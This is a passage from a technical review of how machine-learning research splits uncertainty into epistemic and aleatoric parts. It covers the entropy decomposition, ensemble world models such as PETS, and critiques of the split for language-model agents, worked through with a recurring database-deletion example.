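In another of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples, two groups of points overlap when the learner knows only one measurement of each point. Even the best possible predictor can give only probabilities in the overlap. A second measurement separates the groups completely and removes the uncertainty that looked irreducible. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty are relative to the setting, meaning the possible inputs, the possible outcomes, the model class and the process that generates the data.

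With the extra measurement, the model is harder to fit and needs more data. Suppose the database connection fails whenever a router elsewhere in the building runs out of memory, which happens about one time in ten. An agent that cannot see the router treats the failures as chance. If it then gets the router's readings, but no record of what they were during past failures, it still predicts a 10% chance of failure at first. Its uncertainty is now ignorance, though, because it could learn which readings precede a failure.

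In earthquake engineering too, the split between ignorance and chance depends on the model. The National Research Council panel's *Treatment of Uncertainty* compared two ways to model future earthquakes in the eastern United States. One spreads them at random over a region. The other represents individual faults whose number, position and stress are all uncertain. Because so little is known about the faults, both models give about the same average hazard, but the second attributes far more of the uncertainty to ignorance. *Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction* (Douglas, 2017) illustrated the same shift toward ignorance as methods for predicting how strongly the ground will shake become more sophisticated.

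The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ultimately ignorance. Agreeing on one class of models makes the classification more stable, but the analysts then have to justify that class, since an equally valid one could lead to a different decision. That risk arises when the decision depends on the size of the ignorance and not just on the average hazard. The seismic committee whose method the panel was reviewing had itself called the division "somewhat arbitrary".

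### Labels that record an intention

If the split between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty depends on the model, the modeller may as well choose it openly. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) argue this for engineering risk analysis. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. They defend this labelling as useful in practice because it shows which uncertainties in an analysis somebody could still reduce.

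This definition makes the boundary depend on what the modeller foresees. If only one of two modellers has thought of monitoring the router, they could classify the uncertainty about it differently and both be using the words correctly.

But choosing a label does not settle everything that follows from it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that ignorance can make events statistically dependent, and that a modeller who has mislabelled it may not notice. Suppose a company stores three copies of its data on three disks of the same make, and each disk has a 10% chance of failing this year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three copies is

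0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Now suppose the make is equally likely to be sound, in which case its disks never fail, or faulty, in which case each fails with probability 20%. Each disk still has a 10% chance of failing, but the chance of losing all three is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004

or 0.4%. A modeller who writes off the 10% as chance and then assumes independence will underestimate the risk of total loss by a factor of four. It makes no difference whether anyone intends to test the disks. The modeller can call the uncertainty whatever they like, as long as the calculation includes the shared cause.

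One practical response is to change the labels and check whether anything important changes. Analysts at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory set out to do this in a 2012 report on nuclear safety. Their reactor model was mostly deterministic, and they found it hard to classify its uncertain inputs as epistemic or aleatoric, so they asked whether the study's conclusions would hold under a different classification. If the conclusions hold, the ambiguity doesn't matter for that decision.

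### One question later

An agent can often obtain new inputs faster than an earthquake analyst can, and Kirchhof and colleagues base their case against the traditional distinction on this difference. Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't mention a country. Release dates differ between countries, so the question has several correct answers, and more training on film history wouldn't tell the chatbot which country the user meant. The uncertainty is therefore irreducible at this point in the conversation, but if the chatbot asks "In which country?", the user's next message may remove it.

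Such gaps are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite Min and colleagues' finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, are ambiguous.

One could object that the chatbot hasn't reduced any uncertainty. It made one prediction from a short conversation and another from a longer one, and each has its own fixed amount of chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman can say something similar about their two groups of points, because the second measurement changes the space of possible inputs and therefore the setting. Kirchhof and colleagues answer that a chatbot's input space is the set of all strings up to some length, both before and after the question. The formal setting therefore stays the same, and only the chatbot's position in it changes.

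Kirchhof and colleagues take the rest of the argument from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen. The uncertainty counts as epistemic while the agent intends to keep asking questions, and becomes aleatoric when it decides to stop. If the agent then thinks of another question, the uncertainty becomes epistemic again. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that in a conversation it is ultimately subjective which uncertainties are reducible.

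The argument succeeds against any definition that mentions only the current input and the model, but it is weaker against one that also mentions what the agent can do next. A chatbot that can ask the user about the country differs from a program that must answer from the same text without asking, and this difference is a fact about the two systems.

### A tool that sometimes gives wrong answers

Tools raise the same problem in a form that is easy to calculate. Suppose the database agent has a status tool that reports whether any service reads a table, and that each report is wrong one time in five. The agent starts with a 10% probability that a service reads the table. If the tool reports "no reader", Bayes' theorem gives

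(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7%. What happens when the agent asks again depends on why the tool makes mistakes.

If each query has its own independent error, a second "no reader" report lowers the risk to about 0.7% and a third to about 0.2%, and with enough queries the agent can make the risk as small as it likes. But if the tool looked up each table once and has returned the stored answer ever since, any error it made then is repeated. Further reports add nothing, and the risk stays at 2.7%, although the agent could still learn more by searching the code.

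Whether uncertainty counts as ignorance or chance also depends on what the agent is predicting. If the tool's errors are independent, uncertainty about whether anything reads the table is ignorance, and repeated queries remove it. Uncertainty about the tool's next reply is partly chance. Even an agent that knew nothing reads the table should expect a 20% chance that the next reply is wrong. An agent that confuses these two uncertainties might see contradictory replies and wrongly conclude that nobody can find out whether anything reads the table.

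An agent often won't know which sort of tool it has. Two conflicting reports would rule out a stored answer, but matching reports are much weaker evidence for one, because a tool with independent errors also gives two matching reports 68% of the time.

### What Kirchhof and colleagues would study instead

Kirchhof and colleagues propose that researchers on language-model agents turn to three other topics. The first is underspecification, where the user has left something out. It may be a fact, such as the country in the film example, or the task itself. If a user writes "sort out the old customer table", the agent may not know whether to delete the table, archive it or correct its contents. Its overall prediction is then an average over the possible tasks:

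p(output | request) = sum over tasks of p(output | task) × p(task | request)

More knowledge about databases would improve the first factor in each product, but only information about this user's wishes would improve the second.

They next discuss interactive learning, their term for choosing follow-up questions. It resembles active learning, in which a learner picks the training examples it wants labelled, but it aims to solve the present problem rather than improve the model in general. The agent also has to ask a person, who may not know the answer and may lose patience. An agent that never asks has bad options too, because it can either give a long answer that covers every possibility or silently fill the gaps with its own assumptions.

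Kirchhof and colleagues want an agent to express its remaining uncertainty by describing the competing possibilities, explaining why it cannot decide between them, and suggesting what would settle the matter. The database agent could replace "10% risk" with a statement that the billing service might read the table, that the agent has no access to the billing code, and that the billing team would know.

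*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), a companion post, recommends sorting uncertainties by their source or by the task an estimate is meant to serve. It cites Baan and colleagues' list of eleven sources of uncertainty in language processing, some reducible and some not.

An agent that knows the source of its uncertainty still needs the older distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If the user cannot supply a missing fact, the agent has to judge whether any further inquiry would help.

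They also concede that the traditional terms still usefully convey roughly what a method is for, and that the distinction matters during training, especially for deciding which examples to label. They ask only that researchers define the terms each time they use them. They accept that agents could learn from records of past conversations when to ask questions, at least in standardised settings such as customer service, although an agent that copies a pattern may ask for something the user has already told it. They prefer plain numbers when the recipient is another program, because a program can easily compare a number with a threshold.

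### Fixing the actions, the budget and the time

A natural reply to the sceptics is to specify what the agent is predicting, which checks it can make, what resources it can use on them and when it must decide. The reducible part of the uncertainty is then the part that the best checks within those limits would be expected to remove. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats reducibility as relative to new data, and this definition applies that idea to agents.

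In the ignorance version of the database example, with harm at 100 points, the uncertainty was 9 points, measured as the expected loss of the best action. A search that finds 80% of the services still reading a table would reduce it by 7 points on average. If the administrator knows the answer but is asleep, the amount the agent can reduce depends on when it must decide. If it must decide tonight but has time to search, 7 of the 9 points are reducible. If it can wait until morning and ask, all 9 are reducible. If it must decide before the search can finish, none are.

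Two people who agree on the circumstances and the probabilities will get the same figures. The 2 points that remain tonight come entirely from ordinary ignorance, since the administrator knows the answer. A boundary drawn this way separates what the agent can learn in time from what it can't. The agent needs this to choose between checking and acting, but the boundary doesn't show whether the world is random.

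The National Research Council panel came to a similar view about buildings and power plants. It drew on work by Veneziano showing that if the estimated hazard will stay the same over a project's lifetime, the owner should decide on the present average alone. If new knowledge may change the estimate, the owner should also plan for that change, because a higher estimate can force expensive rebuilding while a lower one brings only modest savings. On this account, the owner's decision depends on how much of the total uncertainty might be explained during the project's lifetime.

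The list of checks is the hardest part to specify, because a language-model agent can write a new script, find a log nobody mentioned or think of a better question. If the list included only the checks the agent had thought of, an agent that deleted a storage volume without considering what else it held would have its uncertainty about the result classed entirely as chance. *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue* similarly complains that human modellers can use the word "aleatoric" as permission to stop thinking. The list should therefore include every check the agent could make, even though the agent then cannot always tell where the boundary lies and may discover only afterwards that a check was available.

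The panel's worry about arbitrary choices also applies to the budget and the deadline, since somebody has to set them, but it is less serious here. Earthquake analysts can choose between equally respectable models of the same faults, whereas an agent's permissions, spending limit and deadline usually come from the people who gave it the task. When those people can change the limits, it makes sense to ask whether the extra time or access would be worth it.

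A boundary drawn for one decision should not be reused for another. The agent that must act tonight can reasonably treat the connection failures as chance, but its developers have months to find the router that causes them. If the agent's log records the failures as "irreducible" and omits the deadline, the developers may never look for the cause.

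## How does the standard entropy formula separate the two?

To work out how much of its uncertainty it can reduce before a decision, an agent needs a loss, a list of possible checks and a deadline. The formula that machine-learning researchers most often use needs none of these. It takes the predictions of several models, or of a whole posterior over models, and splits the entropy of their average in two:

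entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the models' predictions + mutual information between outcome and model

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy is what would remain, on average, if somebody revealed which model is right, and researchers label it aleatoric. They label the mutual information epistemic. It is zero when all the models make the same prediction and grows as their predictions move apart. (Critics dispute both labels, even for ordinary classifiers.)

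### Three ensembles that all average 10%

Suppose ten models each predict the probability that dropping a table will do harm, and their average is 10%. The total uncertainty is 0.469 bits, no matter how the individual predictions are spread.

In the chance version of the database example, all ten models predict 10%, so their average entropy equals the total entropy of 0.469 bits, and the formula attributes none of it to ignorance. In the ignorance version, one model predicts 100% and nine predict 0%, so the average entropy is 0 and the formula attributes all 0.469 bits to ignorance.

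Now suppose five models predict 20% and five predict 0%. This matches the agent that thinks its connection is equally likely to be faulty, failing one time in five, or sound. A 20/80 split has an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the average entropy is

0.5 × 0.722 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.361

and the mutual information is 0.469 − 0.361 = 0.108 bits.

| Predicted probability of harm | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
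| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten models at 10% | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| One at 100%, nine at 0% | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Five at 20%, five at 0% | 0.469 | 0.361 | 0.108 |

The last ensemble has little epistemic uncertainty, even though the agent has no idea whether its connection is faulty, because finding out would not help much in predicting the next deletion. If the agent learned that the connection was faulty, it would know only that one in five deletions fails, not whether the next one will.

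### Why disagreement measures what there is to learn

Suppose the agent drops the table and sees what happens. The result is evidence about which model is right, and Bayes' theorem relates the two:

p(model | outcome) / p(model) = p(outcome | model) / p(outcome)

Take the base-2 logarithm of both sides and average over every combination of model and outcome, weighted by its probability. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so each side becomes a difference between two entropies:

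entropy of the posterior now − its expected entropy after the outcome
= entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the models' predictions

Both lines equal the mutual information. The first is how much the agent expects to learn about the models from seeing one outcome, and the second is the formula rearranged.

We can check this on the ensemble with one model at 100% and nine at 0%. Ten equally likely candidates have an entropy of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.322 bits. If harm follows, only one candidate survives and the entropy falls to 0. If no harm follows, nine survive, with an entropy of log₂ 9 ≈ 3.170 bits. The expected entropy afterwards is

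0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 3.170 ≈ 2.853

which is 0.469 bits lower than before.

Dropping the table is a risky way to get this information, so it is better for the agent to get it from a check. The mutual information is the most that any check on the models can reduce the entropy of the outcome prediction, on average. In the ignorance version, a search that finds 80% of the services still reading a table would reduce it by about 0.33 bits on average, out of a possible 0.469. This limit is analogous to the value of perfect information, but it is measured in bits and doesn't depend on how bad the harm would be.

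### The version for numerical outcomes

When the outcome is a number, such as the length of an outage, researchers often replace entropy with variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

total variance = average variance within the models + variance of the models' means

Suppose five models predict a mean outage of 10 minutes and five predict 20 minutes, each with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The total variance is 34. Of this, 9 is the average variance within the models, which is aleatoric, and 25 is the variance of their means, which is epistemic.

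The two versions can give different proportions. If we write harm as 1 and no harm as 0, the ensemble with five models at 20% and five at 0% has a total variance of 0.09, of which 0.01 lies between the models. Ignorance is then 11% of the total, compared with 23% when measured in bits. Whether most of the uncertainty is epistemic can therefore depend on the measure.

### From choosing experiments to labeling predictions

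Mutual information entered this subject as a way to choose experiments. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) adapted Claude Shannon's information theory to measure how much an experiment would teach someone about an unknown quantity. Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, credits José Bernardo with later justifying the measure through decision theory. Bernardo treated reporting a probability distribution as the decision and argued that the report should be judged by a logarithmic score.

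Machine-learning researchers used the idea to choose training examples in active learning. Computing the expected drop in the posterior's entropy directly is very laborious, because the learner has to update its posterior over all the parameters and compute the new entropy for each possible label of each candidate example. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues avoided this by computing the other side of the equation. For a yes/no label, they needed only the entropies of yes/no predictions, all computed from the current posterior.

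The method is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement because it looks for examples on which the plausible models each make confident predictions that conflict. A learner that picks the examples it is most uncertain about can keep choosing examples from a region where the labels are noisy, and learn very little from them.

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to deep networks that label images or estimate distances in them. Their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty were high at the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera, while epistemic uncertainty was high where the scene was hard to interpret. They found that modeling the aleatoric part was most effective when there was plenty of data, which removed most of the epistemic part. But they needed the epistemic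 part to identify inputs unlike anything in the training data.

In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) labelled the two terms of the entropy formula epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They noted that the epistemic term was already used in active learning, and tested whether it chose better data than total entropy did. In a simulated system with complicated noise, the epistemic term produced a better model after 150 rounds, with an average log-likelihood on test data of 1.18 against 0.57 (higher is better). On another problem the two scores were almost the same, because total and epistemic uncertainty were high in the same places.

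### Substitutes for the posterior

Like an ensemble, a variational method can substitute for a neural network's exact posterior. It gives each weight a bell curve with its own center and width, and adjusts these until the combined distribution is as close as possible to the true posterior. To make predictions, the researcher draws a complete set of weights from the curves, runs the network, and repeats.

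Dropout sampling is easier to add to an existing design. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step. Kendall and Gal kept doing this at prediction time, so the same input gave a slightly different output on each run, and they treated each run as a draw from an approximate posterior.

An ensemble is even simpler, but it requires training several networks. Each starts from different random weights and may be trained on a different random resample of the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the formula for this case, treating every member as equally probable.

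These substitutes can split the uncertainty badly even when they predict well. Depeweg and colleagues compared their approximations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method they used as the gold standard. Their preferred approximation gave a similar split, but a standard variational method did not. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found the same problem in networks of this type, where a common variational method fit the training data well but estimated the two parts inaccurately.

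### PETS: a world model with both kinds of uncertainty

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) builds these ideas into an agent that controls simulated robots. Its algorithm, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), learns a world model by trial and error and uses it to plan.

The world model is an ensemble of five networks. Each takes the robot's present state and an action, and outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. For a single number, training minimizes the average of

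(prediction error)² / variance + log(variance)

A network could make the first term small by always predicting a huge variance, but then the second term would grow. It does best by matching the variance to the typical squared error in each situation, so the variance comes to measure the uncertainty due to chance, without anyone labeling outcomes as noisy.

Each network trains on its own sample of the recorded transitions, drawn with replacement, so some transitions appear several times and others not at all. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where the robot has less experience, so their disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty.

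To plan, the agent follows these steps:

1. Start 20 imagined copies of the robot in its present state and assign each copy to one of the networks.
2. Run every copy through a candidate sequence of actions, drawing each next state at random from the assigned network's prediction.
3. Score the sequence by its average reward over all the copies, and generate further candidates close to the best ones so far.
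4. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, observe the real result, and plan again.

After each trial, the agent retrains the networks on everything it has recorded. If each copy keeps the same network throughout a run, the variance formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance among copies that share a network, averaged over the networks. Epistemic uncertainty is the variance between the networks' average results.

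On all four test tasks, PETS needed fewer than 100 trials to match the eventual performance of PPO, a leading algorithm that learns without a world model. On "half-cheetah", a simulated running robot, it needed 125 times less experience than PPO and 8 times less than Soft Actor-Critic, a more efficient algorithm. A different kind of probabilistic model did slightly better than PETS on the easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart.

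Chua and colleagues also tried leaving out parts of the design. Except on the pole task, the full ensemble of networks with noise terms did best. A single network with a noise term and an ensemble without noise terms both came close behind, and a single network without a noise term did worst.

This is good evidence that a world model should represent both kinds of uncertainty, but weaker evidence that an agent benefits from telling them apart. The PETS planner ranks actions by average reward, which mixes the two, and the paper leaves using epistemic uncertainty for exploration to future work.

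Depeweg and colleagues used the split to choose actions. They trained control policies on fixed sets of past data, with separately adjustable penalties for uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty from chance. In a simulated industrial plant, penalizing ignorance alone gave the best trade-off between running costs and errors in the model's cost predictions, and adding a penalty for chance made the results worse. In a wind-turbine simulator, the best policies had a substantial penalty for chance, probably because turbulence drives up the average cost. The right penalties therefore depended on the task, and a single penalty on total uncertainty could not have suited both.

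### What current world models do with disagreement

Ensembles like the one in PETS are still in use. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) calls them a particularly successful architecture for world models in reinforcement learning. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) lists several different uses for the disagreement among ensemble members. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the predicted reward, so that the agent avoids situations its model does not cover. Plan2Explore instead steers the agent toward uncertainty so that it can learn. A safety filter blocks actions whose outcomes it cannot certify as safe. In *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025), disagreement guides a soft robot's choice of what to try next.

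*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a method called Infoprop to separate the two kinds of uncertainty over many imagined steps. At each step, Infoprop draws one value for the noise and measures the entropy that remains because of ignorance. It uses this entropy to confine the imagined runs to regions where the model is reliable enough. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) instead combines the two kinds by adding the variance within the models to the variance between them. It then plans with a single bell curve, so the planner doesn't have to sample individual models.

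Many newer world models compress their observations into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict the next latent state. According to *Biased Dreams* (2026), researchers typically treat agreement among an ensemble's predictions as a sign that the model matches the real environment. That can be a mistake in long imagined runs. *Nothing to Disagree About* describes work on recurrent world models in which the predictions drifted toward familiar latent states, where the ensemble members agreed even as the imagined run moved further from what would really happen.

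### What the formula assumes

The posterior has to cover whatever the agent is ignorant of. Suppose somebody trains ten networks on thousands of past deletions, with only each table's age and type as inputs. In the ignorance version, one such table in ten has a reader, so all ten networks will learn to predict about 10%. The formula then gives 0.469 bits of chance and no ignorance, although a single search would settle the question. To get one model at 100% and nine at 0%, the candidates have to be hypotheses about this particular table. *Nothing to Disagree About* states the general problem: to a model, anything it cannot read from its inputs looks like irreducible noise. (For a deployed language model with one fixed set of weights, it is not even obvious what the posterior would be.)

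The model class also has to contain the truth, or something close to it. With enough data, several straight-line models of the copying times would all reach the same wrong line, and because they no longer disagreed, the formula would attribute the remaining error to chance. Depeweg and colleagues state their version of this assumption explicitly, taking the real system to be a network of the same kind as their model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think the assumption is to some extent unavoidable, because dropping it would mean comparing whole model classes, which they doubt is feasible.

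The mutual information equals the expected information gain from an outcome only if the agent updates by Bayes' theorem. In the ensemble with one model at 100% and nine at 0%, a single harmful deletion should rule out the nine models at 0%. But retraining ten networks with one extra example among thousands might hardly change their predictions, and the agent would then learn much less than 0.469 bits.

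## Where does the entropy formula fail even for ordinary classifiers?

Even in ordinary classification, critics have found cases where the entropy formula's two terms don't measure the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty they are named for. The formula should work best in this setting, where a model chooses from a fixed list of labels and gets all its information at once.

### Ignorance or disagreement?

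Suppose an agent has narrowed the probability that dropping a table will do harm to two candidates, 0% and 100%, and finds them equally plausible. The total uncertainty is 1 bit. The outcome is certain under either candidate, so the formula attributes the whole bit to ignorance. A newly started agent that knows nothing finds every probability from 0% to 100% equally plausible. Its total uncertainty is also 1 bit, but the formula attributes only 0.28 bits to ignorance and 0.72 to chance.

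Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, find this hard to accept. The agent with two candidates has ruled out every probability in between, so it knows more than the new agent, yet the formula gives it more ignorance. They list properties that good measures should have:

- No measure of uncertainty is ever negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the learner is sure of a single candidate probability.
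- Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when the learner finds all probabilities equally plausible.
- Spreading a belief out around the same average never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty. (In a strict version, it always raises them.)
- Moving a belief toward even odds without changing its shape never lowers aleatoric or total uncertainty. (This also has a strict version.)
- Moving a belief without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

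Mutual information is highest for the two-candidate belief, which breaks the rule about equally plausible probabilities. It also breaks the last rule, because an ensemble split evenly between 0% and 20% has 0.108 bits of mutual information, while one split evenly between 40% and 60% has 0.029 bits, although the candidates are equally far apart in both. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, which is different from ignorance.

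Andreas Kirsch, Lisa Wimmer and David Holzmüller debated the question on Twitter in 2024. Kirchhof and colleagues cite that exchange and describe the opposing school as defining epistemic uncertainty by how much the plausible models disagree about the outcome. By that definition, the two-candidate agent should have maximum epistemic uncertainty, because its candidates make opposite predictions. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the numbers are correct as information theory, since the agent would learn from a single outcome which candidate is true.

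The disagreement school has the better answer for an agent deciding whether to check before it acts. Learning the right candidate would remove all of the two-candidate agent's uncertainty about the deletion, whereas the new agent would still have 0.72 bits of uncertainty on average after learning the exact probability of harm.

The list of properties also has a problem of its own. Take the new agent's belief and replace each candidate probability with a gamble between 0% and 100% that has the same average, so that 30%, for example, becomes a 30% chance of 100% and a 70% chance of 0%. This spreads the belief out around the same average, and the result is exactly the two-candidate belief. By the rule about spreading, the two-candidate agent must have at least as much epistemic uncertainty as the new one. The strict version requires it to have more, which contradicts the rule that the new agent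 has the most. Under the weaker version the two agents tie. Kirchhof and colleagues read the axioms as giving the two-candidate agent almost no epistemic uncertainty, but that doesn't follow from this list. (Wimmer and colleagues also count the spreading rule against mutual information. As they define it, mutual information satisfies the rule, because spreading lowers the average entropy within the models and leaves the total unchanged.)

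Wimmer and colleagues' complaint about the aleatoric term is harder to answer. The new agent doesn't know whether the outcome is random, so the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. The figure of 0.72 is an average over the values the agent considers possible. They also doubt that the two parts should add up to the total. A learner with no data should arguably have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both use the same scale, the aleatoric part must be zero, even when the outcome is a fair coin toss.

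Their experiments showed the same dependence. They trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data, which doesn't change how noisy the images are. In three of four cases, the aleatoric estimate still started high and fell as the data grew. When they shrank the images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, but the epistemic estimates mostly stayed very low.

The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depended on the method used to approximate the posterior. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on rectangles and then tested them on irregular polygons. Both uncertainty estimates rose with an ensemble, but almost only the epistemic estimate rose with a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the weights of one trained network.

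### A poor forecast of what more data will do

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that mutual information is only an estimate, and sometimes a bad one, of how much uncertainty more data would eventually remove, though people often read it as the amount itself.

Suppose a learner considers every probability of heads equally plausible for a coin, and then sees one toss land heads. It now predicts heads with a probability of two thirds, which has an entropy of 0.92 bits. The mutual information, which estimates how much of this entropy further tosses would remove, is 0.20 bits. If the coin is fair, unlimited further tosses will move the prediction to one half and raise the entropy by 0.08 bits. If the coin always lands heads, they will lower the entropy by 0.92 bits. The estimate of 0.20 bits is correct on average over all the coins the learner considers plausible, but wrong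 for both of these.

The paper tested this in two simulations, one with a fair coin and one with numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a mean and variance of 1. Both used conjugate models, which let the learner compute its posterior exactly, and the model class contained the truth, so the errors could not come from approximation or a bad choice of model. After 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, the researchers compared the mutual information, which serves as an estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce entropy, with the actual reduction, and averaged the squared error over 50 random seeds. The estimate could be far off when there were few observations, because a learner with little data simulates its future data badly. It improved as observations accumulated.

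The paper proves that, under suitable assumptions, mutual information has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate based on the learner's beliefs. But that expected error is itself calculated from the learner's beliefs, which may be far from the truth after only a few observations. The paper also cites earlier results, including those of Wimmer and colleagues, in which assuming that all the uncertainty would disappear would have been more accurate than the mutual information estimate.

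This makes it puzzling that mutual information works well for choosing training examples. In the paper's active-learning experiments, total entropy predicted the long-run reduction better, but choosing by mutual information yielded more useful examples.

The proposed explanation is that mutual information works because it also estimates how much information the next observation will give the learner about the model's parameters. In both simulations, it was closer to this quantity than to the long-run reduction. The same is true of the coin. If the coin is fair, the learner will gain 0.12 bits on average from the next toss. The estimate of 0.20 is off by 0.07 for the next toss, compared with 0.28 for the long run.

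Active learners choose one example or a small batch at a time, so the short run is what matters. The paper doesn't claim that the pattern holds everywhere, and it notes that choosing examples to improve the predictions of interest can work better than choosing them to learn about parameters. An agent should probably choose its checks the same way, because it needs to predict what a deletion will do and has no use for most of the model's parameters.

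### Two estimates that rise and fall together

If the two terms measured different things, many inputs would score high on one and low on the other. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10, a smaller set with ten classes. They reimplemented 19 ways of estimating uncertainty. Twelve, including ensembles and dropout sampling, produce a second-order distribution, so the entropy formula applies to them. On ImageNet, every method started from the same type of pretrained network, and they ran each one with five random seeds.

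They then computed the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 if both put the photographs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. (Kirchhof and colleagues later gave the range as 0.8 to 0.999.)

Some correlation is to be expected, because ImageNet contains fewer examples of the kinds of photograph that people find ambiguous, so a model has had less chance to learn about them. Using a related formula, Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of a single ordinary classifier and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image lies from the training data in the network's internal representation.

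The low figure shows that two scores for the same photographs don't have to rise and fall together. It is weaker evidence that the Mahalanobis score measures ignorance in general. That score was the best at detecting corrupted images, but it was also the only one tuned on corruptions of the same type and severity as those in the test. Its advantage vanished when the corruptions were one step more severe.

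The correlations are probably high partly because classifiers tend to spread their probabilities more evenly when an image is unfamiliar. This raises the entropy within each model, and so the "aleatoric" estimate, even if someone who knew the subject would find the image clear. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* gives a compatible explanation, that a learner that lacks knowledge also estimates poorly how much chance is involved.

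The benchmark covered only two datasets, and its networks had finished training on plenty of data, so their epistemic uncertainty may be small. But Kirchhof and colleagues cite a follow-up in which de Jong and colleagues trained on less data and made similar observations. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) discuss work by Kahl and colleagues on image segmentation (labeling every pixel), where the two estimates separated in simulated data but not consistently in real images.

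Christensen and colleagues also ran their own test, in which they hid three image classes during training and then compared how well each estimate detected them. The aleatoric estimate often did better than the epistemic one, even though the hidden classes were a clear case of missing knowledge. Later work has therefore mostly confirmed the entanglement and shown that its strength depends on the data.

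An agent can still use entangled estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to find predictions it should doubt. But it has little reason to trust them when deciding whether to search or abstain, since both estimates will usually be high at once.

### What a small ensemble cannot express

Christensen and colleagues found another problem that comes from averaging a small number of models. Suppose the average risk of harm is 0.5%. A full posterior could put a probability of 1 in 200 on a model that predicts certain harm and the rest on one that predicts none. The total uncertainty would be 0.045 bits, all of it epistemic.

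An ensemble of two networks cannot represent this belief. Each network counts for half of the average, so if either predicted certain harm, the average would be at least 50%. If the average is 0.5%, the two predictions can be no further apart than 0% and 1%. For those predictions, the formula gives 0.040 bits of chance and only 0.005 bits of ignorance.

The table keeps the first network at 0% and raises the second network's prediction. Uncertainty is in bits.

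| Second network | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.052 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.811 | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| 90% | 45% | 0.993 | 0.234 | 0.758 |
| 100% | 50% | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

On a graph with aleatoric uncertainty on the horizontal axis and epistemic uncertainty on the vertical axis, these points lie on a curve. The curve starts at the origin, extends right to 0.5 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, and returns to the vertical axis at 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty. No pair of predictions can give a point between the curve and the vertical axis, although a full posterior could.

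In a larger ensemble, the boundary is made of several such curves, and the unreachable area is smaller. With N networks, this area extends at most 1/N bits along the aleatoric axis, which is 0.1 bits for ten networks. Christensen and colleagues proved the shape of the boundary for two possible outcomes. For more than two, the shape is still a conjecture, though their simulations support it.

Near the origin, the boundary lies in the region where aleatoric uncertainty is larger than epistemic. When an ensemble is confident enough on average, the formula therefore counts most of its uncertainty as aleatoric, whatever the actual cause. With ten networks and two outcomes, this happens whenever the average predicted risk is below about 2%.

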